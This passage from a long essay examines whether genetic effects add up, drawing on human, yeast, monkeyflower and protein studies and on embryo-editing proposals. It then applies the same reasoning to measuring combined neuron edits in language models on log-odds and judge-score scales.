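Hivert and colleagues estimate that dominance accounts for about 0.5% of the genetic variance they could measure. The frequency argument from the previous section can't account for a figure this low. According to Hill and colleagues, complete dominance would leave 20% of the genetic variance non-additive even with the U-shaped distribution of frequencies. Entering the 0.5% share in Hill's formula implies that the first copy of a typical variant has about 1.12 times the average effect of a copy, and the second about 0.88 times. So the two copies of a gene do seem to act almost additively, at least for common variants. This fits a remark by the geneticist James Crow, which Hivert and colleagues quote: "in general, the smaller the effects, the more nearly additive they are".

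Interactions between different genes are much harder to measure. Strangers differ very little in how related they are, typically by about 0.0045 on a scale where identical twins score 1. The corresponding measure for pairwise interactions is the square of this number, about 0.00002, so there is almost no variation to use. Researchers also often observe a neighbouring variant instead of the one that affects the trait. If the squared correlation between the two is 0.8, they recover 80% of the additive variance but only 64% of the interaction variance.

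Hivert and colleagues estimated that pairwise interactions account for an average of 5.8% of the variance in a trait, with a standard error of 3.2%. A second method gave −5.4%. Estimates for single traits are noisy, and for bone density the first method gave an impossible −58%. The true average could be anywhere from zero to about 12%, and at the upper end interactions would make up more than a third of the genetic variance from common variants. The team calculated that a study would need about two million people to have a three-in-four chance of detecting an interaction variance of 5%. Their results are much weaker evidence that epistasis is negligible than that dominance is, though they are often summarised as showing negligible epistasis.

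A larger sample makes it easier to detect interactions between particular pairs of variants. *Beneath the surface of the sum* cites a 2025 search by Jabalameli and colleagues among 3.6 million customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, which found no epistasis in height. They tested all 564,453 pairs of 1,063 variants associated with height, and no pair passed the threshold appropriate for so many tests. At a much looser threshold, 69 pairs passed, but chance alone would produce about 56. For variants with a frequency above 5%, the search would probably have detected any interaction of 1.1 millimetres or more, while a single variant in the study changed height by 1.7 millimetres on average. The search rules out interactions about as strong as the separate effects, but not thousands of much weaker ones, or interactions between variants that have no additive effect, which were not tested.

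Researchers can also pool weak interactions. Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether a variant's effect depends on the rest of the genome. According to *Beneath the surface of the sum*, an earlier version of their study found fewer than one such variant per trait. Smith and colleagues, using a disputed method, reported interaction effects in all 25 traits they examined in the UK Biobank and in 23 of 25 in its Japanese counterpart. The additive variance was still larger for every trait. One reviewer thought the results might even be compatible with no detectable contribution from pairwise epistasis.

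### Rare variants

Interactions between rare variants are harder to detect. If one person in a thousand carries each of two variants, only one in a million carries both, so a database of 500,000 people is unlikely to include anyone with both. Yet theory leaves the most room for hidden interactions among rare variants. Jodeiry, Bass and colleagues (2025), in *The Quantitative Genetics of Human Disease*, argue that two variants that regulate the same gene can interact substantially, and that these interactions can be especially large when the variants are rare.

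Researchers can test whether a rare variant interacts with a person's common variants as a group by using a polygenic score, which adds up the common variants' estimated effects. Kingdom and colleagues did this in 2024 for rare variants that cause developmental delay. According to *Beneath the surface of the sum*, carriers scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower on a test of reasoning, but those whose polygenic score for education was above the 70th percentile reached the population average. The two effects were additive, meaning that the rare variants did not weaken the influence of the common ones.

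*Polygenic background modifies penetrance of monogenic variants for tier 1 genomic conditions* (Fahed, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined rare variants that greatly increase the risk of certain diseases. For breast cancer, a rise of one standard deviation in the polygenic score multiplied the odds of disease by 1.44 in carriers and by 1.57 in everyone else, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% interval for carriers runs from 1.19 to 1.74, so a moderate interaction remains possible.

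The effects here add on the log-odds scale, so the same rare variant can lead to very different probabilities of disease in different people. *The new frontier of newborn screening* reports that, among 80,928 people, a carrier's probability of breast cancer by age 75 ranged from 13% to 76% depending on the polygenic score, and the corresponding range for heart disease was 17% to 78%. *Polygenic scores as modifiers in Mendelian diseases* (Heyne, Ludwig and Schmidt, 2026) concludes that common variants modify the outcome of rare ones in a broad range of conditions, which is compatible with additivity on the log-odds scale. Inherited diabetes is one such condition. *Common genetic variants modify disease risk and clinical presentation in monogenic diabetes* reports that, among people with harmful variants of the gene *HNF1A*, more than 90% of those identified through clinics had diabetes by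 age 40, but fewer than 30% of those in the general population did. Common variants are only one possible reason for the gap, because people who attend a clinic differ from other carriers in more than one way.

All these studies combine one rare variant with a sum of many small effects. They give some reason to expect that the effect of a large change will add to the effects of many small ones. They don't test two large changes together, which is when the yeast deletions interacted.

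### The gap between twins and DNA

Twin studies usually yield higher heritabilities than DNA studies, and *Open problems in human trait genetics* lists this discrepancy as unsolved. For height, twin studies suggest a heritability of about 80%, while common variants account for about 40% of the variance. Rare variants that the DNA studies miss could explain some of the difference. Errors in the twin estimates could also explain some of it, and interactions between genes are one source of such errors.

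The usual formula for heritability from twins is twice the difference between the two correlations, which is A + 1.5I in the notation above. Anyone who assumes there are no interactions therefore counts 1.5 times the interaction variance as additive. Zuk and colleagues call this excess "phantom heritability" because discovering more variants could never account for it.

They show how large the overestimate could be with what they call a limiting-pathway model, in which several biological processes each depend additively on many genes and the trait equals the lowest of them. Their example has four processes, each with a heritability of 50%. Identical twins then have a correlation of 0.624 and fraternal twins 0.354, so the formula gives a heritability of 54%, but the true additive share is 25.4%. A geneticist who had found every relevant variant would seem to have explained less than half of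 the heritability, and might keep looking for variants that don't exist.

Zuk and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. The 71 places in the genome then linked to the disease explained 21.5% of its estimated heritability. If the disease depended on three such processes, interactions would account for 80% of the unexplained heritability, and detecting them could require studying about 500,000 people. The model is plausible because many chemical reactions are limited by whichever input is in shortest supply, but they had no direct evidence that Crohn's disease works this way.

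Estimates of additive variance in school performance can depend heavily on the choice of model. Eftedal and colleagues (2025), discussed in *Beneath the surface of the sum*, found correlations of 0.86 in identical twins and 0.49 in fraternal twins. The standard interpretation is 74% additive variance and 12% shared environment. But 20% additive variance, 35% epistatic variance and 30% shared environment fit almost equally well, in which case most of the genetic variance would be non-additive. The standard interpretation also conflicts with estimates from other relatives in the same data. That conflict doesn't establish epistasis, because identical twins may also have more similar environments than fraternal twins.

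There are reasons to doubt that phantom heritability explains most of the gap. Simulations by Stringer and colleagues in 2013 indicated that, with realistic twin correlations, very high phantom heritability usually requires large shared-environment effects as well. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* cites a within-family analysis of height that estimated a heritability similar to that in earlier studies and found no sign of interactions between chromosomes. Each chromosome also contributed roughly in proportion to its length, as expected if many small effects add up. The question is more open for behavioural traits such as school performance.

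The evidence for additivity is strongest for common variants with small effects, in populations like those already studied. In these cases, adding up average effects accounts for most of the detectable genetic variance, and nobody has yet found interactions that would greatly improve the predictions. Palmer and colleagues analysed only people of British or Irish ancestry, because their measure of dominance depends on how common each variant is. The weights in an additive formula also depend on how common the variants are. None of the human studies altered anyone's genes to test whether the predicted change would follow.

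## From predicting a population to changing an individual

An additive formula can account for most of the differences between people and still be wrong about what a change would do to one of them. For example, the two genes described earlier, A and B, reverse each other's effects. The trait is +1 in people with both genes or neither, and −1 in people with exactly one. If both genes have a frequency of 0.9, the additive formula accounts for 78% of the variance. Adding A raises the trait by 2 in the 90% of people who carry B and lowers it by 2 in the other 10%, so its average effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. If doctors gave A to a thousand random people who lacked it, the average would rise by about 1.6, as the formula predicts. But about a hundred of them would get worse, and the doctors couldn't tell which ones from the average effect.

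### Disabling variants one at a time

The geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated interventions of this kind in *Beneath the surface of the sum*, aiming to bring everyone below the population average on some trait, such as cholesterol. For each simulated person, he disabled whichever of their variants raised the trait most on average in the population, then the next, and so on until the person fell below the target. For comparison, he did the same with pairs, each time disabling the two variants whose interaction raised the trait most.

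When the interacting variants were rare, the additive model missed most of the interaction variance, and disabling single variants often raised the trait instead of lowering it. A few people ended up so far above the average that they ran out of variants to disable. Disabling pairs of variants lowered the trait steadily in everyone. When the variants came from the full range of frequencies, the additive model captured most of the interaction variance, and both methods generally moved the trait in the intended direction.

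A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose that a variant affects the trait only by interacting with many others, and that these interactions are positive as often as negative. Its effect in one person is

effect = e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … ,

where e₁ is its interaction with the first of the other variants, and x₁ is 1 if the person carries that variant and 0 otherwise. To get the average effect, replace each x with q, the frequency of the other variants. Across many variants, the average effects have a standard deviation proportional to q. A variant's effect in one person differs from its average effect with a standard deviation proportional to √(q(1 − q)). The ratio of the two is √(q/(1 − q)), which is 1 when q is 0.5 but only 0.23 when q is 0.05. If the other variants are rare, each person carries a small and idiosyncratic selection of them, and the average effect says little about any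 one person. Assuming normal distributions, the chance that a variant's effect in a given person has the opposite sign to its average effect is:

| Frequency of the other variants | Typical variant | Variant with three times the typical average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 25% |
| 20% | 35% | 7% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |

Someone who begins with the changes that have the largest average effects starts in the last column and moves towards the middle one as the best candidates run out. Each change also alters the individual's background, so effects measured in the original population predict the effect of the next change less accurately.

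These traits are a harder case than real ones, because real variants also have effects of their own. The rare variants in the previous section mostly combined additively with common ones, but nobody has tested large numbers of rare variants together.

An intervention that helps on average can also have no effect on a particular person. In the limiting-pathway model of Zuk and colleagues, the trait equals the lowest of several processes, so strengthening one process does nothing for a person in whom a different process is lowest. With four equally variable processes, three people in four would not benefit from strengthening any given one.

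### The same gene in different backgrounds

Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, measured how much genetic background matters in the yellow monkeyflower. They took seven regions of DNA that affect flower size and vary within a single natural population, and bred them, two at a time, into otherwise genetically identical plants. A plant can have zero, one or two copies of the new version of each region, so each pair of regions gives nine combinations. They grew all nine for 11 pairs and measured three flower dimensions and the number of days until the first flower opened.

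The regions interacted in all four traits. The interactions were typically about as large as the separate effects, but had no consistent sign. In the three flower dimensions, plants with new versions of both regions differed from the additive prediction by less than 0.1 mm on average, but the standard deviation of these differences was between 0.2 and 0.43 mm. The additive model therefore predicted the average across combinations closely, but was often wrong about individual combinations. Some effects reversed. For example, one variant delayed flowering in plants with two copies of another variant but brought it forward in plants with one copy.

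Monnahan and Kelly then calculated what these effects would do in 200 hypothetical populations with different gene frequencies. The average effect of a region could change greatly, and sometimes change sign, when only the frequencies of the other regions changed. This happened even though 60% to 80% of the genetic variance was additive, depending on the trait, so a large additive share does not show that the regions act independently. For flowering time, the additive variance averaged 0.62 with the interactions included and 0.11 when calculated from the separate effects alone, so by this estimate most of it comes from interactions. However, flowering time was the least precisely measured of the four traits, and in flower width the interactions slightly reduced the additive variance.

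Errors in predicting individuals tend to be largest for extreme combinations. Forsberg, Bloom and colleagues (2017) found this in yeast, in *Accounting for genetic interactions improves modeling of individual quantitative trait phenotypes*. They reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' cross between a laboratory strain and a vineyard strain, and chose 15 groups of six genetic locations in which one location, the hub, interacted with the other five. Every location comes in two versions, so a group has 64 possible combinations, with about 70 offspring for each. They could therefore compare the additive prediction for each combination with how well yeast with that combination grew.

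Additive effects explained 28% of the variance in growth on average, and interactions explained only another 5%. But in 14 of the 15 groups, the additive prediction was clearly wrong for at least one combination. In the worst group, it was wrong for 23 of the 64 combinations, and for the most extreme combination it missed by 1.7 standard deviations.

That group affects growth in the presence of indoleacetic acid, and its hub works much like a switch. The six locations explain 36% of the variance in growth among yeast with the laboratory version of the hub, but 3% among yeast with the vineyard version. The additive formula gives each of the other five locations a single weight, which is too small for the first kind of yeast and too large for the second. In yeast with many growth-reducing variants, these errors add up because the errors are all in the same direction.

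Adding pairwise interactions to the formula removed all detectable bias in most groups, and only two groups needed three-way interactions. Forsberg and colleagues chose groups in which they already knew of many interactions, so groups of six random locations would probably give smaller errors. Still, someone who changes many genes or neurons in the same direction creates an extreme combination, and the errors of an additive prediction were largest for extreme combinations.

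### Selection over many generations

Selective breeding tests how far a trait can move when variants accumulate. In each generation, breeders choose parents that are above average, and the next generation's average moves in the same direction. The standard formula is

response = heritability × selection difference,

where the selection difference is how far the chosen parents are above the average. If the parents are 10 units above average and the heritability is 0.5, their offspring will be about 5 units above. Only additive variance counts towards this heritability, because most combinations of genes break up between generations. A cow that owes her milk yield to a lucky combination will have less productive daughters than an equally good cow whose yield comes from many separate effects.

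The response to a single generation of selection therefore can't show whether genes interact. Interactions matter later, when selection has changed the gene frequencies and therefore the average effects. If the interactions have random signs, some average effects grow and others shrink, and the changes roughly cancel. In simulations by Carter and colleagues in 2005, quoted in *Beneath the surface of the sum*, the response in this case stayed almost the same as for a purely additive trait for hundreds of generations.

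Directional interactions change the response to selection. If trait-raising variants strengthen each other, selection turns interaction variance into new additive variance and the response speeds up. The two genes that work only together are the simplest example. As selection raises both frequencies from 0.1 to 0.9, the average effect of each gene also rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Eventually nearly everyone carries both genes, and little variation remains to select. If trait-raising variants instead weaken each other, the additive variance shrinks faster and the response stalls early.

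Breeders have nevertheless changed some traits a great deal. *How to Make Superbabies*, an online essay in favour of editing human embryos, reports that modern chickens are about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl. The same change in human height would make people 14 feet tall. According to the essay, most of the gain came from combining existing variants in one bird, and little came from new mutations.

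Interactions can also produce a large response, so a large response does not prove that the variants acted additively. Forsberg and colleagues cite a long-term experiment in which hub-like interactions helped selection produce extreme changes in the body weight of chickens. The gains in weight have also come with harm. According to the essay, modern chickens are not especially healthy, because breeders care about health only as far as it affects productivity.

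### Editing ten variants at once

Gene editing would change an individual in one step, without generations of selection in between. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated what might happen if doctors could edit the ten most important known variants for a disease in an embryo. They assumed that the variants cause the disease and that their effects add up on a scale of liability, an underlying measure of risk that leads to disease above some threshold. The predicted lifetime risks were:

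| Disease | Without editing | With ten variants edited |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

They predicted that five edits would lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that raises the risk of heart disease, by about five standard deviations. Such large effects are possible because some strongly protective variants are so rare that almost everyone has two copies of the harmful version, and editing an embryo would replace both.

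These predictions depend on knowing which variants are causal. Most variants found in association studies may only lie near the causal ones. If the two top variants for coronary artery disease had no effect of their own, the predicted reduction in risk would drop from 32-fold to less than 10-fold.

Visscher and colleagues acknowledge that, because of epistasis, an edit's effect could depend on the rest of the genome and "therefore, may be unpredictable". They suggest that this background may not be important, because most genetic variation is additive. That is weak support, because a large additive variance is compatible with a highly interactive mechanism, as Visscher himself argued with Hivert and Wray. Visscher and colleagues also expect epistasis to shrink the benefit by some fraction, as a change of environment would. But in Gusev's simulations and in the monkeyflowers, some changes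 had the opposite effect to the one predicted.

There is almost no data on the combinations of variants that editing would produce. The team estimates that one person in two billion carries all ten protective variants against Alzheimer's disease, or about four people alive today. As one possible safeguard, the team suggests limiting edits to combinations that already occur naturally. This would exclude the most extreme proposals, but four people are too few to show that a combination is safe.

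Side effects on other traits may be a greater danger than edits whose effects don't add up as predicted. Many variants that protect against one disease raise the risk of another, and variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection removes them. Visscher and colleagues also modelled stabilising selection, in which individuals near the middle of a trait's range survive and reproduce best. An edit that greatly changed such a trait could substantially reduce a person's health or fertility, even if the trait itself responded as predicted.

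The effect of a natural variant is also a poor guide to stronger interventions on the same gene. Patients with sickle cell disease benefit from having more fetal haemoglobin, a form of the oxygen-carrying protein that the body mostly stops making after birth. Gene therapies that target a gene regulating fetal haemoglobin can raise it much more than the common variant at that gene does, so anyone predicting their effect from the variant would have badly underestimated it.

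*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, argues that the technology has considerable risks and uncertain benefits. Even a single edit is still unsafe. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* describes 2026 experiments in which researchers changed single letters of DNA in one-cell embryos. Some succeeded completely, but others caused unpredictable changes.

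### Overshooting an optimum

*How to Make Superbabies* proposes editing on a much larger scale. It estimates that 500 edits could raise a child's IQ about 50 points above the parents', and that 300 edits, chosen with better data, could produce a stronger genetic predisposition to genius than anyone has ever had. Both estimates are sums of effects measured in people who carry ordinary mixtures of these variants.

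In the online debate about the essay, one critic objected that the effects of variants can add almost perfectly in pairs and still fail to add when hundreds are combined. Suppose many variants adjust the same biological setting, such as the level of a signalling chemical in the brain. If most people have slightly too little of the chemical, every variant that raises it will appear beneficial. A few such variants would help, but hundreds could raise it far past the best level. The critic compared this to height in basketball, where a man of 2 metres has a great advantage over one of 1.7 metres, but a man of 2.6 metres can barely walk.

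To see how pairs could fail to give a warning, suppose that a setting is 100 steps below its optimum, that each edit raises it by one step, and that the loss in performance is the square of the distance from the optimum. The loss is 10,000 before any editing and 99² = 9,801 after one edit, a gain of 199. The gains from more edits are:

| Edits | Additive prediction | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 199 |
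| 2 | 398 | 396 |
| 100 | 19,900 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 39,800 | 0 |
| 300 | 59,700 | −30,000 |

Every pair of edits has an interaction of −2, about 1% of the effect of a single edit. The search for epistasis among 3.6 million people would have missed interactions this small, because it could detect interactions in height only if they were at least about two thirds as large as a typical variant's effect. But the interactions between edits are all negative, so together they halve the gain from 100 edits and cancel the gain from 200.

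Overshooting this severe is unlikely within the normal range of a trait that depends on one setting. Visscher and colleagues note that people's polygenic scores for height have a standard deviation of about 4 cm, roughly 40 times the effect of a typical common variant. If the same were true in the example, someone two standard deviations above average would already be 80 steps closer to the optimum, and each further variant would have only a fifth of its usual effect. Researchers would almost certainly notice such a bend in ordinary data. The objection is stronger for edits that go beyond the normal range, as the essay's larger proposals do, and for variants that act on dozens of separate settings, because each setting then contributes too little to the trait for its bend to be visible.

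Defenders of large-scale editing can point to the chickens, whose weight kept rising far beyond its natural range. This is good evidence that a trait need not reach a limit soon after leaving that range, but it is less reassuring about whether the result is desirable. In the wild, a chicken's best weight is presumably the weight at which it survives and breeds most successfully, and farmers protect their birds from many of the harms of exceeding it. The birds' poor health, which breeders were not trying to improve, looks like the overshoot that the critic described. With intelligence or health, by contrast, people want to improve the performance of the whole system.

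Breeders also check their results in every generation. They breed from the animals that grew well and survived, so they are always selecting on effects in the current genetic background. An embryo with 500 edits would depend entirely on effects estimated before the first edit. *How to Make Superbabies* recognises this advantage of breeding and recommends staying close to natural human variation in the first edited generation. The critic suggested editing 10% of the known variants in some babies, 20% in others and 30% in the rest, but expected this to help only somewhat. The critic thought that finding the real optimum would probably require understanding what the variants do in the brain. The experiment would also take decades and put the children at risk. With a language model, an engineer can make twenty edits, measure the result and undo the last five in one afternoon.

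## How the scale of measurement creates or removes interaction

Whether the effects of two edits add up can depend on how the engineer measures them. Suppose a model gives the honest answer to a question with log-odds of −4, a probability of 0.018. Each of two edits adds 2 to the log-odds, so one edit raises the probability to 0.119 and both together raise it to 0.500. The effects add exactly in log-odds, but not in probability. Each edit alone raises the probability by 0.101, so if the effects added, both together would raise it by 0.202. They actually raise it by 0.482.

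The difference comes from the formula that converts log-odds x into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Its graph is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steepest at 0.5. The same two edits can therefore seem to strengthen each other, add up or weaken each other, depending only on where the model starts:

| Starting log-odds | Probability with no edit | With one | With both | Sum of separate changes | Joint change | Interaction |
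|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.482 | +0.280 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.482 | −0.280 |

Making the edits smaller doesn't solve the problem if there are more of them, because these interactions push in the same direction and accumulate. Starting again from a logit of −4, suppose ten edits each add 0.4. Any one of them alone raises the probability by 0.0086, so the additive model predicts a gain of 0.086 from all ten, but the actual gain is 0.482.

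Log-odds are not always the right scale either. If two edits each raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.3 alone, and raise it to 0.5 together, their effects add exactly in probability. In log-odds, each edit adds 1.35 alone, but together they add 2.20 instead of 2.70, so they interact on that scale.

### Interactions that remain on every scale

Converting probabilities to log-odds changes the distances between scores but keeps their order, so it can change the size of an edit's effect but not its direction. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of how genes determine traits, makes the same distinction for mutations. An increasing curve can explain why a mutation has a larger effect in one genetic background than in another, but not why it helps in one and harms in the other.

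Here is an example in which edit A reverses its effect when edit B is in place:

| Background | Log-odds without A | Log-odds with A | Probability without A | Probability with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without B | 0 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| With B | 1 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

A raises the first score and lowers the second on any scale that keeps the scores in order, so no single number can represent its effect in both backgrounds.

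The two genes described earlier that reverse each other's effects interact on every such scale. The two that work only together are more ambiguous. Each may add one unit of some substance, with the trait appearing at two units, in which case their effects on the substance are additive. We can't tell this from the trait alone, because it is zero in three of the four combinations and rescaling can't make equal scores different.

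Some interactions remain under every change of scale, even though no effect reverses. Suppose that each of three edits raises a score from 10 to 20, that the first and second together raise it to 30, and that the first and third together raise it to 50. If the score were an increasing function of some additive quantity, all three edits would have the same effect on that quantity, so the two pairs would score the same. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of such specific interactions in proteins. Because ranks are the same on every increasing scale, *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics* (2025) uses them to tell these interactions apart from those that a change of scale can remove.

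An additive quantity can produce reversals if the curve relating it to performance has a peak. In the earlier example of overshooting, edits helped below the optimum and did harm above it. Their effects on the biological setting itself were perfectly additive, but changing the scale on which performance is measured could not recover that additivity, because settings on either side of the optimum give the same performance.

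### Global epistasis in proteins

Geneticists call interactions between mutations global epistasis when the mutations have additive effects on a hidden quantity and a single curve converts this quantity into the trait. In *Inferring the shape of global epistasis*, Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin (2018) argue that many interactions that seem idiosyncratic arise this way.

In proteins there is a physical reason to expect it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape to work, and many mutations replace one amino acid with another. In the simplest model, the protein is either folded or unfolded, and each mutation adds a fixed amount to the energy difference between the two states. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* gives the probability of folding as

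P = 1/(1 + e^(ΔG/RT)),

where ΔG is the original protein's folding energy plus the changes from all its mutations, and RT depends only on temperature. This is the same curve as before, with −ΔG/RT as the log-odds of being folded. A very stable protein can absorb one harmful mutation with almost no loss, and then unfold after a second that is no worse than the first.

Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, tested whether this model can predict the combined effects of many mutations. They chose 34 mutations in one small part of a human protein, which can occur in about 17 billion combinations. They measured the protein's abundance in cells for about 129,000 of these combinations, then tried to predict the results from earlier data on single and double mutants. Nearly all the combinations tested had at least 13 mutations. Adding the mutations'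 effects on abundance explained 32% of the variance, while adding their effects on energy and then applying the curve explained 50%.

When the team instead fitted both models to the combinations themselves, the curve had almost no advantage over the additive formula (63% against 62%). With so many backgrounds to average over, the additive formula could absorb most of the curvature into its weights. The choice of scale therefore matters most when someone predicts a large combination from the effects of single changes, as an engineer would when planning an edit of many neurons. Including interactions between specific pairs of mutations raised the figure to 72%, so the curve did not account for everything. The 34 mutations were also a favourable selection, because the team had picked ones that its earlier model predicted would leave the protein working, whereas over 99.9% of random combinations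 of ten mutations should unfold it.

In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reanalysed 20 datasets on antibodies, enzymes and other proteins. They added up the effects of the amino acids to get a score for each variant, then converted the score into the measured trait using an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling. Additive effects explained a median of 59% of held-out variance without the curve and 92% with it. Including pairwise interactions as well as the curve raised the median to 96%.

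The curve helped most where many variants were at the floor or ceiling, so Park and colleagues identified these limits as the main cause of the apparent interactions. In one dataset, only 81 of the 65,536 antibody variants detectably bound to a strain of influenza, and the rest were at the floor. The curve raised the additive share in that dataset from 1% to 97%, but the 97% depends on very few informative measurements.

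For another strain, differences at three places in the antibody matter most. The favourable amino acid at each place raises the score by between 2.1 and 2.6, and a rise of 2.3 multiplies the ratio of bound to unbound antibody by ten. Binding is measurable only when an antibody has all three. This looks like a three-way interaction on the measured scale, although the effects add on the scale of the score.

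### When a curve hides real interactions

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who produced several of the 20 datasets, dispute this interpretation in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They point out that many of these datasets already record binding energies, which should add without any transformation. They think that when many variants don't bind, the reason is often that binding requires several mutations together, for instance because no single point of contact is strong enough. Fitting a curve would then wrongly give each mutation a strong separate effect.

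They also simulated a protein with 12 variable sites, additive effects and four pairwise interactions, but no curve. When they plotted the scores against the predictions of an additive model, the points bent as if the measurements had hit a limit. In the published version of their paper, however, Park and colleagues simulated data using interactions estimated from a real protein, again without a curve, and found that fitting an S-shaped curve did not hide the interactions.

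The two results are compatible. All four interactions in the first simulation were negative, and directional interactions bend the total much as a ceiling does, while interactions with mixed signs mostly scatter the points. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* uses such plots to separate a curved scale from specific interactions, but when the interactions are directional, the plot alone may not distinguish the two, and one needs an independent reason to prefer a scale. Dupic and colleagues recommend asking whether the quantity should be additive at all, whether the scores are within the range of the test, whether a few specific interactions could explain the bend, and whether the transformation makes the model simpler.

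### Log-odds in language models

Log-odds are also preferable to probabilities in a language model because the logits are roughly a sum of the components' contributions. Two experiments support this choice, although neither edited neurons.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of a certain personality or outlook. They varied the strength of a steering vector, m, and the number of examples in the prompt, N, and fitted the formula

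log-odds = am + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ,

where a, b, γ and α are constants. The formula has no term for an interaction between steering and examples. Even so, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. In probability, the same two influences interact strongly. Increasing either one changes little at first, then shifts the answers suddenly, then has little further effect, and adding more of one brings the sudden shift in the other forward. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and it breaks down when steering is very strong.

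*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) fitted additive formulas to the log-odds of binary answers across random variations of a prompt. In 16 models, these formulas explained a median of about 75% of the held-out variance, and between 54% and 93% in nine tenths of the cases. Interactions or other departures from additivity were therefore sometimes considerable.

For two models, they also divided the variance by order of interaction. In Qwen2.5-7B, single effects accounted for 87.3%, pairwise interactions for 9.5%, and interactions among larger groups for the remaining 3.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, single effects and pairwise interactions together accounted for 95.2%. Each variation was present in half of the prompts, so extreme frequencies can't have inflated the additive share, as they can in natural populations. But these are average effects of changing the text while the model's weights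 stayed fixed. They support looking for additivity on the log-odds scale, but they don't show how much edits to the weights would interact.

### Yes/no choices and scores from a judge

Tests of a model's values often record only which of two answers it chooses. If the model always gives the more probable answer, its choice changes only when the log-odds cross zero. Suppose the log-odds of the honest answer are −5 and each of three edits adds 2. The log-odds are −3 after one edit, −1 after two and +1 after three. Someone who recorded only the choices would find that no edit changes the choice alone or in a pair, and would infer a three-way interaction between edits whose effects on the log-odds are additive.

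A floor can also hide a change for the worse. If an edit moves the log-odds of a harmful answer from −8 to −6, the model gives that answer about once in 400 attempts instead of once in 3,000. A test with a hundred attempts would most likely record no harmful answers either way. But if a later edit or an unusual prompt adds 6 to the log-odds, the probability of the harmful answer rises to 50%, compared with 12% without the first edit.

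Other tests have a person or a second model score each response from 0 to 100. If a model scores 80 for honesty and each of two edits adds 15 points, the additive prediction for both is 110. The score can't exceed 100, so the measured interaction must be −10 or lower, which makes the edits look redundant. The scale may also be uneven, so that moving from 85 to 95 takes a much bigger improvement than moving from 45 to 55. A joint effect somewhat larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects is therefore weak evidence that two edits interact inside the model. The evidence is much stronger if an edit raises the score on its own but lowers it when made after another edit, provided the difference is larger than the judge's usual inconsistency.

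Researchers can check for a ceiling by repeating the test on harder questions, where the model starts with a lower score. An interaction that the scale creates should then shrink or change sign, as in the first table. If the interaction persists at several starting scores, real redundancy is more likely. When the answer is a single token, researchers can avoid much of the problem by reading the logits directly.

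Researchers should measure effects in log-odds on each prompt before averaging. Suppose the log-odds are −4 on half the prompts and +4 on the other half, and two edits each add 2 on every prompt. The average probability rises from 0.500 to 0.558 with one edit and to 0.750 with both. Converting these averages back into log-odds gives an effect of 0.23 for one edit and 1.10 for both, which falsely suggests a strong interaction. To predict behaviour from additive effects, researchers have to add them to each prompt's log-odds, convert each total into a probability, and then average the probabilities.

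## Why neuron effects add, and where they stop adding

Small changes to neurons have nearly additive effects because a transformer adds its components' outputs, and because any smooth function is almost a straight line over a short distance. The additive prediction becomes less accurate as the changes get larger or more numerous, and when one neuron feeds into another. All of this follows from the architecture, so we can work out where to expect interactions before measuring anything.

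### Where additivity comes from

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, as described earlier. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the heads within an attention layer add too. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own matrix and adding the products. The stream after the last layer is therefore

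final stream = token vector + sum of head outputs + sum of neuron outputs.

The logits are a linear function of the residual stream, apart from a final rescaling step. Suppose one neuron in the last layer adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the honest answer per unit of activation, and another adds 0.2. Raising both activations by one unit then adds very nearly 0.5.

Neurons in earlier layers also affect the output through the layers that follow, which are not linear. But in current models these layers are smooth functions, and a smooth function f satisfies

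f(x + a + b) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)a + f′(x)b

when a and b are small. Take f(x) = x² and start from x = 10. Adding 0.1 raises the result by 2.01, and adding 0.1 twice raises it by 4.04, so the interaction is 0.02, or 1% of a single effect. If each step is 1 instead, the effects are 21 and 44 and the interaction is 2, or about 10%. Steps ten times as large have roughly ten times the effect but a hundred times the interaction.

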